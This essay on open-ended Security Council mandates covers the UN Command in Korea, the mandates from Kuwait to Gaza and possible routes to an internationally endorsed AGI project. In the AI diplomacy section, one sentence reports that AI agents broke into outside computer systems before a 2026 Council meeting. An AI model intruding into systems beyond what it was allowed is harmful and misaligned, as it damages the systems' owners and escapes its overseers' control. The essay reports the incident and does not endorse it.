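A compromise would not require a new law. In November 2000, the UNC and North Korea's army agreed that South Korea could administer a strip of the DMZ for a railway and a road, while the UNC kept its formal authority. The UNC could similarly let South Korea administer routine visits to areas cleared of mines, with a deadline for any objection.

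### Fences, mines and a remark in Washington

In June 2026 the UNC and South Korea also disagreed about whether North Korea had violated the armistice. After a report that the North had put up barbed wire 80 metres from the demarcation line, South Korea's defence ministry called this a clear violation. The UNC said in a fact sheet that fences and road repairs were lawful if they stayed north of the line and brought in no heavy weapons, and that the North could also lay defensive mines there. It added that South Korea had more than 36 road, fence and clearance projects in its own half of the zone, and that the UNC applied "the same standard to both sides".

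The 1953 armistice supports the ministry more than the UNC acknowledged. Paragraph 13 required both sides to remove minefields, wire and other hazards to the commission's staff from the DMZ, but both have fortified their halves for decades. Under a strict reading, much of the South's construction would also violate the armistice, which is a good practical reason for the UNC's looser reading. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, made a different criticism, telling Yonhap that the UNC was tightening its control over the South when it should also have been speaking up about the North.

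Relations were not wholly bad. In July the ministry that had backed the access bill decided to give the UNC an award for its contribution to peace in the border area (서울신문, *통일부, ‘DMZ 갈등’ 유엔사에 공로 포상… 화해 돌파구 될까*, 2026). But Bosack observes that successive governments have praised the command in public while worrying about how much authority it should have (*North Korea tensions expose Seoul’s uneasy relationship with UN Command*, 2026).

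The mine explosion of 21 September showed why Seoul still needs the UNC. 김 (2026) reports in *나경원, 野 105명과 '北지뢰' 진상규명 결의안 공동발의* that South Korean soldiers were clearing a new path for a UNC field investigation when the explosion happened. The UNC had stated in June that a North Korean mine south of the line would automatically break the armistice, and a joint investigation found that the North had planted mines there. On 7 October the defence ministry told parliament that it wanted more joint investigations, followed by formal notices of violation to the North, according to *국방부 "北 MDL침범, 유엔사 공동조사 후 정전협정 위반통지 추진"* (김, 2026). The government evidently believed that the UNC's name would strengthen its complaints.

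The same day, Chung went further and called for an end to the war and a stable peace system in place of the armistice (The Korea Times' *'Fundamental peace' becomes 'more crucial' following DMZ blast* (2026)). That would lawfully end the UNC's control of the DMZ, but only through an actual agreement. A declaration that the war is over, which President Moon Jae-in proposed in 2021, would probably not meet the test in paragraph 62.

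A week later, on 14 October, General Brunson made matters worse by telling a conference in Washington that, from the UNC's perspective, "the Republic of Korea begins at the southern boundary fence" (Teo, 2026, *DMZ dispute exposes deeper fault lines in US-South Korea alliance*). Taken literally, this put Daeseong-dong outside South Korea. Lawmakers from the ruling party demanded an apology, and Seoul complained to Washington. According to a government source, the Americans said they understood and shared the objection (Bahk, 2026, *S. Korea conveys concerns to US over USFK commander's DMZ remarks*).

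The UNC issued a correction on 18 October, saying that its responsibilities in the zone were "military and administrative" and did not alter South Korea's sovereignty. Brunson had blurred this distinction, which is correct because the armistice gave the commander duties in the zone without changing sovereignty over it.

At the same conference Brunson suggested delaying the transfer of wartime operational control over South Korea's forces, which Seoul wants to complete by 2028. Seoul and Washington had agreed in 2014 that the transfer would depend on conditions, and Brunson argued that North Korea's better missiles had changed those conditions. A South Korean defence official replied that the transfer would never be possible if the standards kept changing. The Combined Forces Command, not the UNC, holds this control, but Seoul faces the same difficulty with both, because either arrangement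 can last indefinitely if the United States has a large say in the conditions for ending it.

By November both sides were trying to calm the dispute without giving up their positions. Officials had complained at parliamentary hearings that their plan for a "peace zone" in the DMZ was not progressing as they had hoped (Bosack 2026, *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded*). On 20 November Chung and Brunson visited Panmunjom together. Chung acknowledged the UNC's part in keeping the armistice, while Brunson promised cooperation and reaffirmed the command's responsibilities (Hwang 2026, *Unification minister, UNC chief visit Panmunjom*).

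Brunson defended the UNC again on 2 December, at a security forum in Seoul, calling it "a living legal instrument" and not a relic of the Cold War. 김 (2026), in *오세훈 "진정한 자주, 홀로 행동하는 것 아냐"*, also reports what South Korean specialists said there. Lee Shin-wha, a political scientist at Korea University, said the growing need for the UNC did not contradict demands to readjust its powers. Kim Yeol-soo, of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs, wanted decisions on access to be transparent and predictable. He also asked the UNC and South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff to agree on one version of the demarcation line. While they use different versions, they can disagree about whether a North Korean soldier has crossed the line.

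### For and against an open end

Deterrence is one argument for leaving a mandate open. If North Korea attacked again, Russia or China could veto a new resolution, but the UNC already has a headquarters, eighteen members and bases in Japan. Other governments could send help through it without waiting for a vote. The deterrent has some value, but probably less than its supporters suggest, because American and South Korean forces would do most of the fighting under their own treaty and the other members could decide not to take part.

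Continuity is a stronger argument. The UNC and North Korea's army still talk, even though North Korea calls the command illegal. In 2024 the North told the UNC in advance that it planned to cut the roads and railways to the South, and it later gave notice of fences and road repairs. The UNC has also warned North Korean troops who were working close to the line, and reports that they then moved back. This channel is most useful in a crisis, when nobody has time to negotiate a new one. But the channel depends on the armistice, which would remain in force if Resolution 84 ended.

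These benefits have to be weighed against what governments voted for in 1950, which was to help repel an invasion. They did not agree to a border authority, a base agreement in Japan or a recruitment drive seventy years later. South Korea has also changed since then, and it still has no agreed procedure for taking back control of access to its own territory.

The United States also has little reason to declare the task complete. The UNC gives it allied officers, the prestige of the UN flag and a firmer claim on bases in Japan, at modest cost. An American government may sincerely believe that peace has not been restored, and so far it would be right. Other governments can challenge that judgement only by persuading the United States, which benefits from keeping the command.

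A drafter can preserve continuity without making the whole mandate permanent. The ceasefire machinery should last until a settlement replaces it, but the command, its name and its membership can come up for review every few years. A majority could then end them with a year's notice, and no state would have a veto. The text should also name who takes over any duties the commander has acquired by then. In 1975 both camps wanted the UNC dissolved, but the plan failed partly because they had to agree on a successor at the same time.

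## How later mandates were written, from Kuwait to Gaza

For forty years after Resolution 84, the Security Council hardly ever asked states to use force on its behalf, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto what the other wanted. One small exception came in 1966, when the Council called on Britain to use force if necessary to stop oil from reaching the rebel government of Southern Rhodesia through the Mozambican port of Beira. It named a single tanker, the *Joanna V*, that Britain could arrest. Even this precise mandate had no end date, and British warships patrolled off Beira for nine years.

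When the Cold War ended, the Security Council began to issue such mandates regularly. Their drafters corrected several faults of the Korean text but repeated others, one of them word for word.

### Lending out the Council's powers

Lawyers usually explain these mandates as a delegation of power, a doctrine Danesh Sarooshi set out in full in *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999). On this account, the Council may lend its Chapter VII powers to states if it keeps overall authority over their use. It must therefore set an objective clear enough for other governments to tell when a state has exceeded it. It must also supervise the state, at least by requiring reports, and be able to change or revoke the grant. Niels Blokker discussed similar conditions in *Is the Authorization Authorized?* (2000), an article on the coalitions that had fought under such mandates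 since the Gulf War.

In *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a report for an association of international lawyers, Vinuesa (2009) argues that the Security Council can let states decide how to carry out a task but must itself decide why and when to use force.

By these standards Resolution 84 was a poor delegation. American officials decided for themselves that the objective covered North Korea, the reporting clause set no standard, and any permanent member can block a repeal. A defender could answer that the Council only recommended action in 1950, so it delegated nothing, and the states fighting in Korea were using their own right of collective self-defence. That argument is harder to make for mandates since 1990, because the Council has usually "authorized" force in them.

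The Security Council's power to take back a mandate is the hardest condition to meet, because any permanent member can veto a resolution ending the mandate (the "reverse veto"). A fixed end date avoids this problem because the mandate expires unless the Council votes to renew it.

Some critics think the Security Council should not delegate enforcement to states at all. John Quigley called the practice privatization and a threat to multilateralism in *The “Privatization” of Security Council Enforcement Action* (1996). The objection is that enforcement passes from a body acting for all members to the few states that volunteer, which usually have their own interests in the outcome.

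Defenders answer that the Council has no forces, because no state ever signed an Article 43 agreement. They can also point to the Charter. Article 48 lets the Council choose which members will carry out its decisions, and Article 53 lets it use regional organizations for enforcement under its authority. Vinuesa describes the result as a central decision with decentralized implementation. This is a good answer to the claim that the Council may never rely on volunteers. It does not explain why the Council should give them open-ended terms, and the terms have varied a great deal:

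| Mandate | Commander | Objective | Reports to the Council | End date | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea 1950 (Resolution 84) | A unified command under the United States | Repel the attack and restore peace and security in the area | From the United States, "as appropriate" | None | The Council, subject to veto, or the United States by resigning |
| Kuwait 1990 (678) | None named | Enforce the resolutions on Iraq and restore peace and security in the area | States keep the Council "regularly informed" | None | The Council, subject to veto |
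| Afghanistan 2001 (1386) | Lead states in turn, Britain first | Help the Afghan authorities keep Kabul and its surroundings secure | Periodic, from the force's leaders through the Secretary-General | Six months, renewable | Lapses unless the Council renews it |
| Iraq 2003 (1511) | A "unified command", in practice American | Contribute to security and stability in Iraq | From the United States, at least every six months | When Iraq's political transition is complete, with a review within a year | The Council, subject to veto |
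| Iraq 2004 (1546) | The same | The same, with tasks set out in annexed letters | From the United States, every three months | The same, with a review after twelve months | The Council, which promised to end it if Iraq asked |
| Libya 2011 (1973) | None named, in practice mostly NATO | Protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone, without an occupation force | States inform the Secretary-General at once, for the Council | None | The Council, subject to veto |
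| Gaza 2025 (2803) | A unified command acceptable to the Board of Peace | Demilitarize Gaza, protect civilians, train police and other tasks | From the Board, every six months | 31 December 2027 | Lapses unless the Council renews it |

### Resolution 678 and the war over Kuwait

Resolution 678 authorized the states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not comply with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. Every permanent member was present, so the vote avoided the objection still raised against the Korean mandate, that a permanent member was absent.

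The drafters also left out the UN's name and flag. The United States led most of the coalition's forces and a Saudi general commanded the Arab contingents, all under their own flags. Governments have not had to argue about whether the 1991 coalition was a United Nations body, though they have argued about the legality of later attacks on Iraq.

The objective was again too broad. States could act to uphold Resolution 660, which demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". They could also act to restore international peace and security "in the area", the same phrase as in the Korean mandate. The reporting clause was nearly as loose as the one in Resolution 84. Vinuesa concludes that the Council's supervision was "rather illusory", because it had not set a time limit or specified the kind of measures states could take. In practice, the states reported on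 their own interpretation of "all necessary means".

The resolution permitted members to help Kuwait but did not require them to. According to Vinuesa, a resolution that obliged every member to help could not have passed, because most had no interest in fighting or were unable to fight. The Council therefore needed volunteers, and it had little to bargain with if they disliked its terms.

The open wording did little harm in 1991. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped well short of Baghdad. President George Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the UN mandate. They also feared a long occupation and the loss of their Arab partners, so the mandate was probably one of several restraints.

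### An old authorization for new wars

In April 1991 the Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, which required Iraq to destroy its weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new resolution, arguing that the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force. Russia answered that Resolution 687 gave no state the right to act alone, and that further use of force required another Council vote.

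The same argument was used in 2003 to support invading Iraq. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences. The American ambassador assured members that the text contained no hidden trigger for war. Early the next year the United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution to clear the way for force, but withdrew it because it had no chance of passing. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, then told Parliament that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms had revived the authority given in Resolution 678.

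The texts give this argument some support, but the case against it is stronger. Resolution 678 authorized action to restore peace in the whole area and set no end date, and Resolution 687 affirmed it except where the new text changed it. But Resolution 678 authorized only states helping Kuwait to act, and Iraqi troops had left Kuwait twelve years earlier. Resolution 687 also reserved to the Council any "further steps" needed to secure peace. The governments that went to war had just failed to find the votes for it in the Council, so they could hardly claim to be acting on its authority.

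The chapter *When the Security Council is Divided* identifies imprecise authorizations and implied mandates as two problems that tend to arise when members disagree. Resolution 678 produced both. An end date would have prevented the 2003 argument that the resolution still authorized force against Iraq. By then, opponents of the war could not repeal the resolution because the United States and Britain could veto the attempt.

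The Council did not condemn the invasion of Iraq. In May 2003 it recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers, and in October, in Resolution 1511, it authorized a multinational force "under unified command", which in practice meant the troops already there. Vinuesa sees this as acceptance of a fait accompli. As in 1950, the Council had little power to set terms for an army already fighting.

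### Limits on territory and troops

Drafters had begun to write narrower tasks into other mandates. In December 2001 the Council authorized an international force in Afghanistan for six months, and only to help keep Kabul and the surrounding area secure. Resolution 84 had contained no such geographical limit. When governments wanted to extend the force to the provinces, they returned to the Council, which agreed in October 2003.

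Command of the Afghan mission also passed from state to state, first Britain, then Turkey, then Germany and the Netherlands together. Rotation prevented one state from treating the mission as its own, but every few months the contributors had to find another government able and willing to run it. NATO took over permanently in August 2003. The Council still accepted the idea of a lead state twenty years later, when it authorized a mission in Haiti "with a lead country", according to *Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023).

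The limits in Afghanistan applied to only one of the foreign forces there. The United States ran a separate and initially larger campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which it justified as self-defence. A commanding state with a second legal basis for using force can obey a narrow mandate while pursuing wider aims in a separate operation.

The Council's mandate in Libya was narrow but proved easy to broaden. On 17 March 2011 the Council voted, by ten votes to none with five abstentions, to let states protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The resolution excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". NATO and its partners fought almost entirely from the air, and no foreign army occupied the country, but the bombing also helped rebels overthrow the government. The intervening governments could argue that civilians would be in danger while Gaddafi's army was attacking them.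 Russia and China complained that those governments had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change.

The ban on an occupation force was easier to enforce than the requirement that force be used to protect civilians, because anyone could see whether a foreign army was in Libya. Judging whether an air strike protected civilians or helped an offensive required knowing the target and the pilot's orders. Russia and China had let the Libyan resolution pass by abstaining, but they vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, and Russia cited Libya as a reason.

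### End dates in Rwanda, Iraq and Libya

The Council has also set firm end dates. In June 1994 it authorized a two-month operation in Rwanda, under French national command, to protect people in danger. France withdrew its last troops on time in August, although other governments had urged it to stay longer.

In Iraq, the expiry date mattered because the government had to ask for an extension. Under Resolution 1546 of June 2004, the mandate would expire at the end of Iraq's political transition, and the Council promised to end it earlier if Iraq's government asked. But ending it early still seemed to require a vote that the United States could veto. From 2005 the Council instead renewed the mandate each year to a fixed date, at Iraq's request. Vinuesa observes that renewal came to depend heavily on the host government's wishes.

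In late 2007 Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, asked for the mandate to be extended for one more year and said it would be the last extension. The United States then had to negotiate directly with Iraq for permission to keep its troops there after 31 December 2008. The resulting agreement required all of them to leave by the end of 2011, although the Bush administration had long resisted a timetable. Public opposition in Iraq and falling support for the war in the United States also contributed to this deadline. But the mandate's expiry date allowed Iraq's government to withhold consent to another extension, an option South Korea has never had because Resolution 84 has no expiry date.

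The Libyan mandate had no end date, but the Council ended it within eight months, by a unanimous vote a week after Gaddafi's death. Libya's new leaders had wanted NATO to stay longer. No permanent member wanted to continue, so none used its veto. An open-ended mandate can end quickly if the states carrying it out are ready to leave, but drafters cannot assume they will be.

### The vote on Gaza

Resolution 2803 of 17 November 2025 endorsed President Donald Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza, where a ceasefire between Israel and the Palestinian armed group Hamas had begun the month before. The UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025) records thirteen votes in favour and none against, with China and Russia abstaining. Both rivals of the United States were present and could have vetoed the resolution. Under the Namibia opinion of 1971, their abstentions did not affect the validity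 of the vote.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told members that this was no time for "endless debate and lawyering" and that a vote against the draft was a vote to return to war. His best argument was regional support. Algeria, which had negotiated for the Arab states, said that those states had publicly endorsed the text and that the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, had welcomed it.

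Other governments had slightly more influence on the draft than in July 1950. Pakistan said its suggestions led to the call to maintain the ceasefire and the requirement to report to the Council. It also asked for a clearer mandate for the force and a larger role for the UN, but got neither. Slovenia wanted regular briefings in addition to written reports, and France wanted the Council to meet whenever events required it. South Korea, which had no vote on the Korean mandate in 1950, was on the Council this time. It voted in favour and asked the Council to stay closely involved.

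China's delegate complained that the United States had rushed the text and left it "vague and unclear" about the new bodies it created, according to the press release *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), from the United Nations. Russia objected that the force's tasks could make it a party to the conflict. Russia had circulated its own draft, which would have put the force within the UN's peacekeeping system. Russia said it let the American text pass because the Palestinian Authority and many Arab and Muslim states supported it, according to *The Security Council as Architect* (Southey, 2025).

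### A board between the Council and the force

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* places a new institution, the Board of Peace (BoP), between the Council and the soldiers. The Board is a transitional administration that oversees Gaza's government and reconstruction. It also gives "strategic guidance" to a temporary International Stabilization Force, which deploys "under unified command acceptable to the BoP". The Council neither chooses the commander nor asks a state to choose one. In January 2026 the White House announced that an American, Major General Jasper Jeffers, would command the force.

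The annexed plan names "President Donald J. Trump" as the Board's chair, but does not specify whether the post goes with the presidency or provide for a successor. It is therefore unclear who would chair the Board if he died, resigned or left the presidency while the mandate was in force. Naming a person also goes further than Resolution 84, which placed the command under a state and let that state replace its general.

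The Gaza force is to help secure the borders, destroy military infrastructure, take weapons from armed groups, protect civilians and aid operations, and train a Palestinian police force. These tasks are much more specific than the Korean mandate to restore peace in the area, but the last item on the list lets the commanding side go beyond them by adding any "additional tasks as may be necessary" to support Trump's plan.

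Israel's withdrawal depends on milestones that Israel, the force, the plan's guarantors and the United States will agree on. Israel may keep troops in a "security perimeter" until Gaza is "properly secure". This test has the same weakness as the one in Korea, because a party that benefits from staying helps to decide when the danger has passed.

The clauses on reporting and expiry are better. The Board must report in writing every six months, and its authority and the force's expire on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts. Any renewal of the force must be in "full cooperation and coordination" with Egypt and Israel, a phrase the resolution does not define. Expiry would end the Board's authority in Gaza but would not dissolve the Board, which the Council recognized as having its own legal personality.

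### The legal dispute over Resolution 2803

Southey argues that this arrangement strains the delegation doctrine. After the conflicts in Kosovo and East Timor, the UN governed both territories through its own organs, which answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. The Board is outside the UN, and the head of state of a permanent member chairs it. The Council set no criteria for choosing the Board's members and did not guarantee Palestinians a seat.

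Resolution 2803 arguably meets the doctrine's formal conditions better than most of its predecessors. It lists tasks, requires regular reports and has an end date, and the Council formally keeps the subject under consideration. Southey goes too far in saying there is no mechanism for UN oversight, since the Council can withhold renewal. But until the end of 2027 the Council's oversight depends largely on reports that the Board writes about its own work, and the United States could veto an earlier attempt to change the terms.

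The Palestinians' right to self-determination raises a more serious legal objection. The resolution makes a "credible pathway" to statehood depend on reforms by the Palestinian Authority and on reconstruction. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice had advised that Israel's presence in the occupied territory was unlawful and that self-determination could not depend on negotiations with Israel. Southey asks whether the Council exceeded its powers, because many lawyers regard self-determination as a rule that even the Council cannot override. Sierra Leone voted in favour but said the Council could not suspend this right or attach conditions to it.

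East Timor voted for independence before the UN took over its government, but nobody consulted the people of Gaza about the plan. Supporters can cite the Palestinian Authority's approval, but it did not govern Gaza and could not easily speak for everyone there. Several Council members voted for the plan despite these doubts because fighting might otherwise have resumed. Algeria also insisted that earlier resolutions remained valid and that the annex, which rules out occupation and annexation by Israel, bound all parties. These are reasonable arguments for a short transition, but they would become weaker if the Council kept renewing the arrangement without progress towards Palestinian self-government.

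Responsibility for harm is also uncertain. Southey warns that Israel could claim to be relieved of its duties as an occupying power while the Board had immunity. The Council allowed the Board and participating states to agree on privileges and immunities for the force's personnel, but created no body to hear claims. Gaza's civilians could therefore find it as hard to hold anyone responsible for an injury as Korean civilians did.

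### A year of waiting

More than a year after the vote, the force still had no date for entering Gaza. The ceasefire had stopped the heaviest fighting, but most of the plan stalled soon afterwards. The force needed Israel's agreement because the resolution required close consultation with Israel and Israeli troops controlled the way in.

Israel gave that agreement several times. In July 2026 its security cabinet cleared the legal path for troops from "friendly countries" such as Uganda and Morocco (Reuters, *Israel to allow international force into Gaza under Trump ceasefire plan*, 2026). On 9 November, *Israel approves deployment of first 250 foreign troops in Gaza* (Cregor, 2026) reported that Israel had approved the first 250 soldiers and that six countries, including Indonesia and Kazakhstan, were willing to take part.

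On 29 November Israel's cabinet approved an "initial pilot" with a narrower mandate than the Council's (Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza*, 2026). Its only task would be to disarm Hamas. Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail, Gazze'de Uluslararası İstikrar Gücü'nün görevini Hamas'ın silahsızlandırılmasıyla sınırlamak istiyor* notes that this leaves out tasks such as protecting civilians, securing aid routes and training police. Hundreds of Moroccan and Ugandan soldiers were expected along the line between the areas under Israeli and Hamas control, according to media reports (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel approves initial deployment of Gaza stabilization force*). Israel signed an agreement on the force's legal status the same day (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*).

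The United States, as the commanding state, widened the objective in Korea, whereas in Gaza Israel has so far been able to narrow it from outside the force, even though the United States chairs the Board and an American was chosen to command. Control of the territory has mattered more than authority over the force. Israel has security reasons for putting Hamas's disarmament first, and Hamas has not kept its commitment to disarm. But a force that can only disarm one side will find it harder to persuade civilians that it is there to protect them.

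The Board used its reports to press both parties. On 17 November 2026 it warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk without swift action (Associated Press' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026)). Its chief official, Nickolay Mladenov, addressed the Council by video on 30 November. According to Lee and Magdy's *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026), he blamed Israel and Hamas for the delays and warned that there would be no plan to return to if the ceasefire collapsed. At the same meeting, Waltz urged Israel to admit the Palestinian committee that was supposed to run Gaza's services.

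Mladenov briefed Trump in person later that day (Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026). This second meeting probably mattered more, because Trump could put more pressure on Israel than the Council could. The Board of Peace also gave Israel a list of demands, including that it let future Palestinian police officers train in Egypt and return (The Jerusalem Post, *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*).

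These reports were franker than most reports on Korea, perhaps because the Board was mostly describing other parties' failures. They may have helped bring about the approval of 29 November, but that approval also followed months of American pressure and still left out most of the Council's tasks.

### Which clauses changed behaviour

End dates and easily observed limits have had the most effect. France left Rwanda on schedule, the United States had to bargain with Iraq to stay, and the force in Afghanistan operated only around Kabul until the Security Council extended its area. In each case, a state that wanted to remain longer or operate more widely needed someone else's agreement.

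Reporting clauses have mostly had little practical effect, even as they became stricter. By 2004 the United States had to report on Iraq every three months, a far tighter rule than "as appropriate", but the Council's real control over the force came from renewing its mandate each year. Broad purposes such as restoring peace or protecting civilians have also done little to restrain states, because the states using force were the first to interpret them. Consultation has worked when the government consulted had the power to stop the operation, as Iraq's did by 2008 and Israel's does in Gaza.

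An end date can also help a party that wants the mandate to fail. The Gaza force's mandate was set to expire about twenty-five months after the vote, and nearly half of that time had passed by the end of November 2026 without an agreed date for the force to enter. Israel or Hamas could gain from waiting, and Russia and China can veto a renewal or demand concessions for it. Drafters could reduce this risk by counting the term from the force's arrival and setting a later final deadline for the whole mandate.

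## Routes to an internationally endorsed AGI project led by one state

No international body or coalition has yet given a government a mandate to build AGI. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), writers who imagine a joint project usually compare it with the Manhattan Project or with CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper adds a comparison with Intelsat, the satellite organisation. The UN Command in Korea is a less common comparison, but it fits the case in which other governments endorse a project run by the government that already has the technology.

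An AGI project led by one state could gain international endorsement in three ways. The UN Security Council could adopt a resolution, allied governments could sign a treaty, or other states could endorse a national or company project already under way.

### Why a leading state might want endorsement

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the 1960s. COMSAT, the company it set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other governments had signed any agreement. Forethought finds that foreign governments put little pressure on the United States to share the system. The United States shared it mainly because a system imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union, and because it needed other countries' permission to put ground stations on their territory.

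Chips are the most concrete reason for a state leading an AGI project to want partners. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the semiconductor supply chain. Any of them could threaten to restrict supplies to a project that excluded it. A coalition that included all four would remove that threat and could keep the best chips from rivals.

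Partners could also supply researchers. American companies can already hire foreigners, but hiring them for a secret government project would be harder without agreements on security clearance. Money is a weaker reason to seek partners, since private investors already pay for the leading models. In September 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that trillions of dollars were going into AI, according to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

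Endorsement might also make rivals less afraid. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries outside the first AGI project may expect it to dominate them. They might then steal its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), neglect safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. Approval from allies alone would not calm these fears and could increase them, because the coalition would be stronger than the leading state by itself. Thompson's argument about mandates implies that, to be reassured, rivals would need to see the leading state accept limits that a state planning to dominate them would refuse.

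### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have mostly discussed rules for AI rather than building it together. At a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea's president on 24 September 2025, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could shift power to a few companies, countries or individuals. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the United States "totally" rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025).

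The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told members that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for common standards and an incident-reporting system. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

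Of the two leading AI powers, China called for shared global governance, while the United States again rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

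Smaller powers have begun to organize. That week 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger oversight of the most powerful AI systems (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026)). The United States and China were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the countries wanted mandatory safety tests and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

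The US government has preferred narrower arrangements. In September 2026 it made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the main American AI companies signed an accord on voluntary safety standards and independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), and no other government is a party to it. Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves.

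The nearest thing to a new joint project is the Kyoto Vision of October 2026, which the United States led and 16 other countries endorsed. It promotes wider access to computing power for researchers and the use of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", in scientific research (IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)), but it does not set up a project to build AGI.

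### A Security Council resolution

To repeat the Korean method, the Security Council would first have to determine that there is a threat to the peace. It could then recommend that members supply chips, staff and data centres to a project under one government. The first step is plausible. France argued at the 2026 meeting that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibilities.

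The recommendation would be much harder to pass than in 1950. China and Russia could veto it, and neither is likely to be absent, as the Soviet Union was then. They did not veto the American plan for Gaza in 2025, but that plan had Arab support, and an American AGI project would affect China's security far more directly. China would also expect the United States to veto any later resolution to end the mandate.

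The United States is also an obstacle. In 1950 it wanted the Council's endorsement, but its officials now describe UN involvement in AI as a threat to American freedom of action. They might accept endorsement without oversight, which is close to what their predecessors got in Resolution 84, but they would have to abandon a public position they have held for more than a year.

Even a successful Security Council vote would leave out some of the states that matter. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* observes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. None of the four countries that MacAskill and Hadshar name as critical to the chip supply has a permanent seat.

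An AI disaster could change these calculations as quickly as the invasion of South Korea did in 1950. The Council might then ask the state with the best models to lead the response, for example by shutting down a dangerous system or repairing damaged networks. Members would have little time to negotiate limits. If they described the task as restoring peace and security, the commanding state could later argue that it needed to build more powerful AI to finish it. A Council resolution would be the hardest of the three routes to reverse, but without such an emergency it is also the least likely.

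### A treaty among allies

A treaty would not need China's or Russia's consent. A leading state can also share formal control while keeping most of it, as the United States did with Intelsat. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements to own a global satellite system. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system, and American presidents appointed three of its fifteen directors.

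Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first. The rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. It could pass ordinary decisions alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

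The interim agreements also committed the United States to negotiate permanent terms. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973:

| | Korea, 1950 | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A command under the United States | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| American share of votes | None needed, since Washington decided | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
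| Partners' formal say | None | Needed for fourteen kinds of decision | One vote per country in an assembly, and votes by use among investors |

Intelsat's partners gained a reduction in American control that the contributing states in Korea never obtained. The United States had agreed to hold new talks in exchange for quick and favourable interim terms. That promise had some value partly because a global satellite system still needed other countries to use it.

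An AGI project might need its partners much less once it had succeeded. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI very rapidly, the first project could become so much more capable than everyone else that it turned into a de facto world government. Its governing board would by default decide whose instructions the AI obeyed. They stress that this is speculative. If it happened before the date for new talks, the partners would have little bargaining power.

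MacAskill and Hadshar still think that this possibility makes a coalition of democracies more desirable. In their example, each leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders all had to take part, and their intentions were independent, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

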